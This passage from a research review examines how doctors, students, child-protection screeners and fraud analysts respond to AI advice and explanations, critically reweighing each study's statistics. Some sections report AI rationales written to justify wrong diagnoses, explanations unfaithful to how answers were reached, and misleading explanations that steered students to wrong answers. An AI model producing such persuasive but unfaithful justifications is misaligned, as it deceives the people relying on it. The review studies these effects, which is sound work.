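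Written rationales had one clear advantage for physicians, which was that their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 (1 is a perfect match). With written rationales, the correlation was 0.49. This advantage held when the AI was wrong, while the other formats made physicians' confidence a worse guide. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians are wary of text from language models and therefore think harder about it, which is plausible but speculative. The improvement could matter in practice because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among the public, however, wrong advice with a written rationale made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

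### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the advice. In the human-first order, participants made a diagnosis, saw the advice and could then change their answer. In the AI-first order, they saw the photograph and the advice together, then reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared.

Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, but deferential participants were more common in the AI-first order. The difference averaged 8.4 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and was 19 points among physicians who saw written rationales. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. But the figure for physicians is fragile because the experiment divided 153 of them among four formats and two orders. Each combination had about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

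*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research that seems to favour the opposite order. In that research, suggestions significantly improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis is harder to talk out of it whether she is right or wrong. Asking for her opinion first therefore prevents some over-reliance but adds some under-reliance, which was already the larger problem among the German dermatologists who switched to correct advice in only 10% of cases. The better order depends on which mistake is more common and which does more harm.

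### Radiologists and step-by-step rationales

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment gives a more favourable picture of written rationales. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of quiz cases for doctors. A case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

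| Format of the advice | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning that leads to one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

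The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with five diagnoses. But the reasoning cannot explain all of the difference, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It solved 16 of the 20 cases in this format, compared with 15 in the single-diagnosis format. One extra right answer in 20 can raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point gap.

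Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from the effect of correctness. In one analysis that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a right answer with the step-by-step format were still about 1.7 times as high as with a single diagnosis and 2.8 times as high as with five.

Another analysis kept only cases in which the correctness of the diagnosis and of the explanation was the same in all three formats. In these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which no longer had a significant advantage. This comparison is fairer, but it appears to rest on only eight cases, judging by the percentages. The high accuracy also suggests that the AI was right about nearly all of them, so the comparison provides almost no evidence on whether reasoning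 helps radiologists catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

Other adjustments also weakened the result. After adjustment for radiologists' experience and skills, the lead over the single-diagnosis format was significant only at the looser 10% level, and the lead over the list of five was not significant. After adjustment for decision time and text length, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 but remained significant.

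Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. To examine this, they calculated how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI:

| Format | AI right, explanation correct | AI right, explanation incorrect | AI wrong, explanation correct | AI wrong, explanation incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
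| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five possible diagnoses. But they resisted wrong advice just as well when they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, so the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning helped them catch errors. The list may instead have made errors harder to catch. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see five possibilities are less likely to think of a sixth.

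Whether the explanation was correct made little difference. In the step-by-step group, radiologists agreed with right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was incorrect and 90.8% when it was correct. The percentages imply that half of the AI's 16 right diagnoses came with an incorrect explanation, as did all four of its wrong ones. The radiologists were not necessarily careless, because rejecting every diagnosis with an incorrect explanation would have meant rejecting eight right diagnoses along with the four wrong ones. They may have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid less attention to the explanation.

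The radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in all three formats, so one could not have identified the most accurate group from their ratings. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

### Misleading explanations and novice students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested people with much less experience. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to three equal groups, which received correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had completed their basic courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Solan's news report *Study* (2026) gives the results:

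| Explanation | Right answers | Average confidence (out of 3) | Wrong answers that matched the misleading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, even in wrong answers. Students with correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases. The misleading explanations often began with accurate statements and drew a false conclusion from them, so checking only the opening facts would not have revealed the error. On the questions where the misleading explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students chose the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with 18% of students without an explanation.

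Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear: in the misleading group, 91% of answers were wrong and 70% of those matched the promoted option, so students chose that option about 64% of the time. The lack of benefit is puzzling. Only 23% of answers were right after a correct explanation, and it would be strange if students found false arguments so much more convincing than true ones. The misleading texts may have pointed more plainly to one option. The questions were also very hard for these students, since guessing among the five options would produce 20% right answers.

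*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, points out that the comparison group had no help from a language model. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a misleading rationale from the effect of the wrong answer it supported. Students in the misleading group also received only wrong explanations, and no usable system would be wrong every time.

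In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students helped by a language model that was usually right diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* that students who had not yet begun clinical training gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

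### Explanations in a conversational system

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung disease in 40 cases each, using a prototype chat system. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read a patient's records before the system gave its diagnosis and an explanation, and then they chose one of three possible answers. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with highlighted phrases. The system was wrong more often in half of the cases than in the other half.

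| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Mental effort (higher is worse) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and because nearly every answer was right, no format could have improved accuracy much. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, and eight of the 22 liked it best, partly because it was the most familiar. Decision trees took less mental effort. As in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the format people preferred did not make them more accurate.

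The doctors' accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5% with the less reliable system. Each set of cases contained five patients, so if even one suggestion per set was wrong, the doctors must have rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong suggestions. Reading the records first and having a short list of answers may have helped them. They took longer with the less reliable system, particularly with decision trees, where the average time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that the doctors spent the extra time checking. Every format included an explanation, so the experiment could not show whether explaining the advice was better than not explaining it.

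### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A written rationale may not describe how the AI reached its answer, even when it reads as if it does. In the skin experiments, an image model chose the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues then sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V and told it to justify the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V had no information about the image model's calculations, so its text could match them only by coincidence.

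A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. When the same model produces both a diagnosis and the reasons for it, reasons written after the diagnosis cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written first, as in the step-by-step format, can influence the diagnosis but may leave out other things that did. For example, a hint in the wording of the question might push the model towards one disease while its reasoning includes only textbook signs. Researchers can apply an erasure test here too, by deleting some of the steps and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

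Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research in which language models' explanations did not reflect their decisions, and accept that such explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning. GPT-4 gave incorrect explanations for half of its correct diagnoses, which fits this concern. In those cases, the model reached the right answer either by luck or through something the explanation did not describe.

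As Jacovi and Goldberg's invented text classifier illustrates, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much a doctor can learn from a convincing rationale. After she reads one, the odds that the advice is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

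Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If it writes a convincing rationale for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, a convincing rationale raises the probability that its answer is right to 92%. If it instead writes one for 80% of its wrong answers, the probability rises only to 82%. A convincing rationale is therefore very little evidence for a diagnosis when the model can write one for any diagnosis. A doctor can still use the text as a list of things to check, such as the border of a mole.

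### Expertise, task and accuracy

Four experiments allow a comparison between advice with a written rationale and advice with little or no explanation. The third row below comes from Khanna and colleagues' experiment, in which medical students chose between drugs:

| Participants and task | How often the AI was right | Effect of the rationale on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public, two possible diagnoses | 83% | +2.9 points |
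| Primary care physicians, open question | About 79% | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Medical students, five possible drugs | 73% | +3.3 points |
| Radiologists, open question | 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% without | +7.2 points, partly from better advice |

The results for the physicians and radiologists are too uncertain to establish a contradiction, although they seem to conflict. The confidence interval runs from −20.7 to 4.4 points for the physicians and from 0.3 to 14.2 points for the radiologists. A small benefit of one to four points would fit both.

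Differences in expertise explain part of the pattern. Xu told Zewe that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. That fits the radiologists, who rejected most wrong advice when they saw a single diagnosis. It fits the primary care physicians less well, because few of them could name the right disease without help. The radiologists also followed correct advice about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that experts protect themselves mainly by checking the diagnosis.

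The task affects how much damage wrong advice can do. Lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, so wrong advice could turn many right answers into wrong ones. On an open question that few people can answer alone, most of those who follow wrong advice were already wrong. Lay people would therefore appear to suffer more harm than physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiments even if both groups followed wrong advice equally often.

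The accuracy of the AI accounts for much of the remaining difference. Xu and colleagues' participants saw mostly correct advice, so persuasive text could raise the public's average score even though it also did harm. Teng and colleagues' misleading group saw only wrong explanations, so persuasion could only lower that group's scores. The GPT-4 models in the skin and radiology experiments are now old, and a more accurate model would make a net benefit more likely. But if newer models also argue better for the mistakes they still make, each mistake will be harder to notice.

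All of these experiments took place in medicine, and their results may not carry over to social work, where advice is harder to check.

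## Eye tracking and think-aloud studies: how experts read explanations

An experiment that compares decisions can't show whether anyone read the explanation. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, doctors who accepted a correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation may have read the explanation and disregarded it, or they may never have looked at it. Researchers can investigate this with eye tracking, which records where a person looks, or with a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they work.

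Eye trackers use a webcam or glasses with small cameras. Researchers mostly count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Fixations show whether someone looked at an explanation, for how long, and whether they went back to the patient's chart. Other measures give a rough idea of mental effort. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* describes changes in pupil size as another sign of mental load.

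Eye tracking shows where people look, but not why. A doctor who keeps looking back at a chart may find it interesting, fail to understand it or suspect a mistake. A doctor who only glances at a simple bar chart may still understand and use it. Thinking aloud can reveal some of the reasons, but Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) caution in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that talking adds mental work and can change how people approach a task.

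### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

At Imperial College London, 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. Nagendran and colleagues analysed the gaze of only 19 physicians, because the eye-tracking glasses did not work reliably for the rest. These 19 were less experienced than the whole group. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of all 38 in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

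For each patient, the physician first chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations:

- a sentence on how much better the recommendation was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five most important factors
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

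The physician could then change the doses, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the AI's recommendation. The researchers had invented the advice, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
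| Average fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on explanations | 75 | 94 |
| Physician would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The increase in attention to explanations could be due to chance, although 19 physicians are too few to rule out a real difference. Physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could probably see that the AI's doses were dangerous without investigating the reasons.

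The explanations for each patient were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so the study doesn't show what physicians would do with an explanation that exposed the mistake. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and physicians might have more reason to read the explanations if the error were subtler.

Festor and colleagues state in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes those who only asked for senior help. Physicians would have stopped the advice themselves in 83% of the 76 unsafe trials. They would have let it go ahead in the other 13 or so, though in roughly seven of those they wanted a second opinion. The nurse argued for the advice in half of the unsafe trials, and two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

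Advice can also influence a physician's own prescription. Festor and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{AI's dose} - \text{first dose}}.$$

A physician who plans 100 ml of fluid, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml toward the recommendation, an influence of 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were so extreme, the same influence could mean a larger change in dose. Noradrenaline doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

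### Explanations that use dermatologists' own criteria

The intensive care physicians saw explanations that AI developers commonly use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations closer to the way doctors reason. Dermatologists had marked training images with the visual features they use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI learned to name these features and outline them on a new image. It displayed only the explanation it was most confident in.

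In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with only the AI's diagnosis to help them. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

Average balanced accuracy rose 2.8 percentage points, from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per person. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was 3.2 points among those tracked by webcam and 2.3 points among the 25 who wore eye-tracking glasses, though the second figure could be due to chance.

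Everyone saw the explanations in the second session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or greater care. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that participants recognised the pictures, but they could still have become better at the task. A comparison group that saw only the diagnosis both times would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the explanations.

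The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI:

| Average fixations per image | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as mental effort and suggest that explanations did not reduce this effort but may have redirected it towards understanding the reasons. Difficult lesions could also have caused both the disagreement and the longer inspection. The higher counts with explanations are hard to interpret because the screen showed more to look at. The counts also don't separate fixations on the lesion from fixations on the explanation, so they can't show whether the dermatologists who improved were the ones who had read the explanation.

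Part of the gain may have come from dermatologists following the AI more often. Among the 753 diagnoses with usable gaze data, they disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% in testing, so slightly more agreement would probably have raised their scores even if they had not checked its reasons. More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations, but they benefited from the explanations about as much as less experienced colleagues.

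### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, recorded 24 intensive care clinicians as they talked through treatment decisions for four real patients with sepsis. The clinicians worked without AI for the first patient and with a written AI recommendation for the second. For the third, they also had a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five possible treatments. The researchers chose cases where the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

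Seven clinicians ignored the advice and relied on their own assessment. Three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, of twelve, accepted some parts of the advice and changed or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One clinician, advised to start a drug that raises blood pressure, would have given fluids first and added the drug if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours. Another agreed with the general plan and was happy to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid.

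Their comments also showed how they misread the SHAP chart. One clinician had assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the clinician spent extra effort guessing where the advice had come from. Another couldn't see why a low urea value would favour fluids over the blood-pressure drug, and rejected the advice.

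The chart lacked the information to answer that question. The AI first sorted patients into 750 groups and then chose a treatment for each group, and the SHAP values explained only why a patient belonged to a group. The clinician had misread the chart as explaining why the AI chose the treatment. A record of the final decision would have shown only that a clinician rejected the advice after seeing an explanation.

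To settle a disagreement with the AI, clinicians often looked for information that was not on the screen. Eleven mentioned a bedside check, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. They considered the results more reliable than any information the AI had used.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, followed up with a think-aloud study in which 25 physicians in specialist training worked through more complex sepsis cases. One display listed the features that made a patient typical or unusual among 100 similar patients, and others showed risks or what earlier clinicians had done. Physicians used this information to resolve contradictions in a case and to consider other treatments. They valued it when it suited their immediate goals and added to what they already knew. Only five or six physicians saw each combination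 of display and patient, so the study provides better evidence of how physicians reason than of how the displays rank.

Negotiating may protect patients from bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They varied the form of the advice, not the explanation. In 56.3% of decisions, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the options that an expert panel rated best. If they had always followed the recommendation, that figure would have been only 31.8%.

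When the recommendation was poor, these physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about blood-pressure drugs. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best options than treatments further away. Physicians without AI chose a best option 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for these physicians, but the difference could be due to chance. The physicians with AI clearly improved on the poor advice, but they might have done as well without it. A study that recorded only whether they followed the recommendation would have counted the neighbouring treatments as simple rejections.

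### What experts say they use and what they use

Professionals' opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how they use it. The intensive care physicians in London gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as expected for the space they took up on the screen, compared with about three times for the list of important factors. The past cases contained more text, which takes longer to read, so the extra gaze did not show that physicians found them useful.

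In the 2023 think-aloud study, clinicians rated the AI's advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had only 24 decisions per format, so they could have missed a modest effect. The chart may also have changed how clinicians thought about a case without changing their choice of treatment, since several found the explanations demanding and rated the cases as harder.

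*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in hospital staff planning. The study tested a prototype that suggested schedule changes, such as giving someone a day off when a shift had too many staff. The participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants, who plan nurses' shifts, and four other nurses. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order.

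Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The software adds penalty points to a schedule for staffing problems and broken rules, and the phrase named the penalty that the change would reduce most. The explanations were therefore faithful by design, though incomplete.

Of 49 comments about explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. Five participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. However, participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed. Three participants never noticed the explanations, which appeared in grey text under each suggestion.

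When shown explanations, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and a smaller share on the schedule (63.5%, down from 71.2%). Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the explanations as reassurance and checked less themselves, but the time needed to read the extra text could also explain the shift. The study did not measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether looking less at the schedule did any harm.

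In another part of the study, thinking aloud revealed a mistake that eye tracking alone would have missed. The software drew a shaded band around its forecast of how much care patients would need, wider where the forecast was less certain. When the researchers asked for the most uncertain day, participants often picked the day on which the band was highest instead of widest, even when the screen included a note on how to read it. Eye tracking would have shown them looking at the band whether they were judging its height or its width.

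## Workplace studies: explanations in child protection, fraud review and hospitals

Participants in an experiment usually use a new system for an hour or two, and nobody is harmed if they get a case wrong. Professionals may use a system at work every day for years, with other cases waiting and a manager who can question any decision. They may also know things about a patient or family that aren't in any database. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most studies of how people work with AI are isolated laboratory trials or use crowdsourcing platforms. It argues that researchers need to observe agencies directly to see how time limits, organisational pressure and scarce resources affect decisions.

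Researchers can't ethically give an agency wrong scores about real children to see what happens, so workplace studies have to rely on events that occur anyway. Several things often change at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a result.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline. A call screener collects information about the family and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a caseworker to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both the screener and the supervisor have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

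According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the original version used county records about everyone named in the report, including earlier child-protection cases, criminal history and use of public benefits. It used these to estimate how likely the county was to remove each child from home and how likely each child was to be the subject of another report. It converted the estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest. If two children scored 9 and 12 for removal and 15 and 11 for another report, the screener would see 15.

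A removal score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label. Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. The tool showed no reasons for its scores, though screeners could look up the family's records separately.

In May 2024, Allegheny County's Department of Human Services still described the score as one source of information among several, and said that screeners always have the discretion to weigh it against everything else (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The county wants the tool to help staff miss fewer at-risk children, do fewer intrusive investigations of low-risk families, and use data more consistently.

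### Overriding scores that a fault had made wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that some scores were wrong. A fault had made its database return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, compared them with those staff had seen up to December 2017, and found that most of the errors were small.

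Staff did use the scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but after it they investigated 71% of reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, up from 58%.

However, staff did not follow the scores automatically. They investigated 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the fault had lowered a high-risk family's removal score by more than 12 points, they were as likely to investigate as when the mandatory label appeared.

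Agreement with the recalculated score doesn't prove that a decision was right, because that score can also be wrong. But the investigations provide some independent support, because the caseworkers who carry them out do not see the score. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

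Staff corrected these errors without any explanation of the score. They had heard the call and could open records that contained the right information. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a file that listed six would have known at once that something was wrong. But she might also have trusted the summary and never opened the file.

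*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners sent more reports for investigation than junior and temporary screeners, even when the reports had the same characteristics and displayed score. The score had not made screeners' decisions as consistent as the county had hoped.

### Guessing at the reasons

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Staff could correct the tool's score because they knew the families rather than because they understood the model. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, although it had been in use for about five years. One screener asked the interviewer which factors it used, and another compared relying on it to "religious faith".

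The county publishes detailed documents about the model but tells its staff little, because it worries that they could adjust what they enter to get the score they want. Staff therefore worked out their own explanations. They bet on what the next score would be and discussed surprising ones with colleagues. Some made their own counterfactuals by calculating a score with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected it.

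Their guesses were often right, but not always:

| What some staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | They do |
| Younger children get higher scores | This is largely true |
| More people in a report raise the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raise it, but more children lower it |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
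| The current allegation makes no difference | The model has used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

These beliefs mattered because staff used them to decide when to disregard a score. For example, if parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, a screener might conclude that the number of reports had pushed the score up and that the child was in no danger. This is good reasoning if the reports did raise the score, but if something else raised it, the screener may have dismissed a real warning.

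An explanation could be especially useful here because staff often have information that the model lacks. In one case, a score seemed high mainly because it included the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Showing how much each relative's records added to the score would have confirmed or corrected that guess. Several workers asked for this kind of information, and researchers have since redesigned factor displays for child-protection staff.

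The county's worry that screeners might manipulate the score is reasonable, but secrecy did not remove their opportunity to do so. Screeners choose the categories that describe an allegation, and one screener who believed these categories affected the score avoided selecting too many in case they raised it unfairly.

### Disagreement and pressure to agree

Some staff followed the score because they felt they had to. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the mandatory label, and several believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One supervisor said "someone's watching". Some admitted they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. Staff also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious, and they doubted that anyone used the justifications.

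One screener said that the score had never changed her recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, she saw a high score and changed her recommendation from closing a report to investigating it, saying, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough for the mandatory label. The researchers would have recorded that she didn't rely on the tool if they had only interviewed her, and might have concluded that she trusted it if they had seen only her decisions.

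Better explanations could have helped staff defend a decision, though they would not have removed this pressure. Caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate reports that seemed harmless, and supervisors struggled to explain why they had sent those reports. Several workers wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected.

Some of the disagreement was about what the tool predicts. Staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the score estimated the risk of removal over the next two years. One screener noted that only the county can remove a child, so the county's own involvement makes removal more likely. Even a completely faithful list of factors would explain a prediction that some staff considered irrelevant to their decision.

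Staff had most trouble with middling scores, roughly 10 to 14, and usually disregarded them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found the same habit in transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who paid attention to very high and very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's history and had no information about the context, and they were unlikely to change their decision. These objections may often be right, but staff who can't see the reasons for a particular score can raise them against any score they dislike.

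### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Fraud review is easier to study experimentally, because researchers can use past transactions and find out which were fraudulent. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who review orders for an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score. Software approves low-scoring orders and rejects high-scoring ones, and the analysts review those in between, where the model is least certain.

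The analysts judged 200 orders from the transaction details alone and another 200 with the score as well. They then judged 300 orders with each of three feature attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (designed for models made of decision trees). Each explanation listed the six most important factors, in red if they suggested fraud and in green if they suggested a genuine order.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but made it more like their job. Jesus and colleagues had selected the orders so that about half were fraudulent, whereas the real rate among reviewed orders is 15%. The new experiment used the real rate and let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It included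 500 orders in each condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen factors and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
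| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Details, score and random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

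In 2021, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations brought no further benefit and slowed analysts down, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The 2022 times include ten minutes for every order that an analyst referred, so about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added came from extra referrals.

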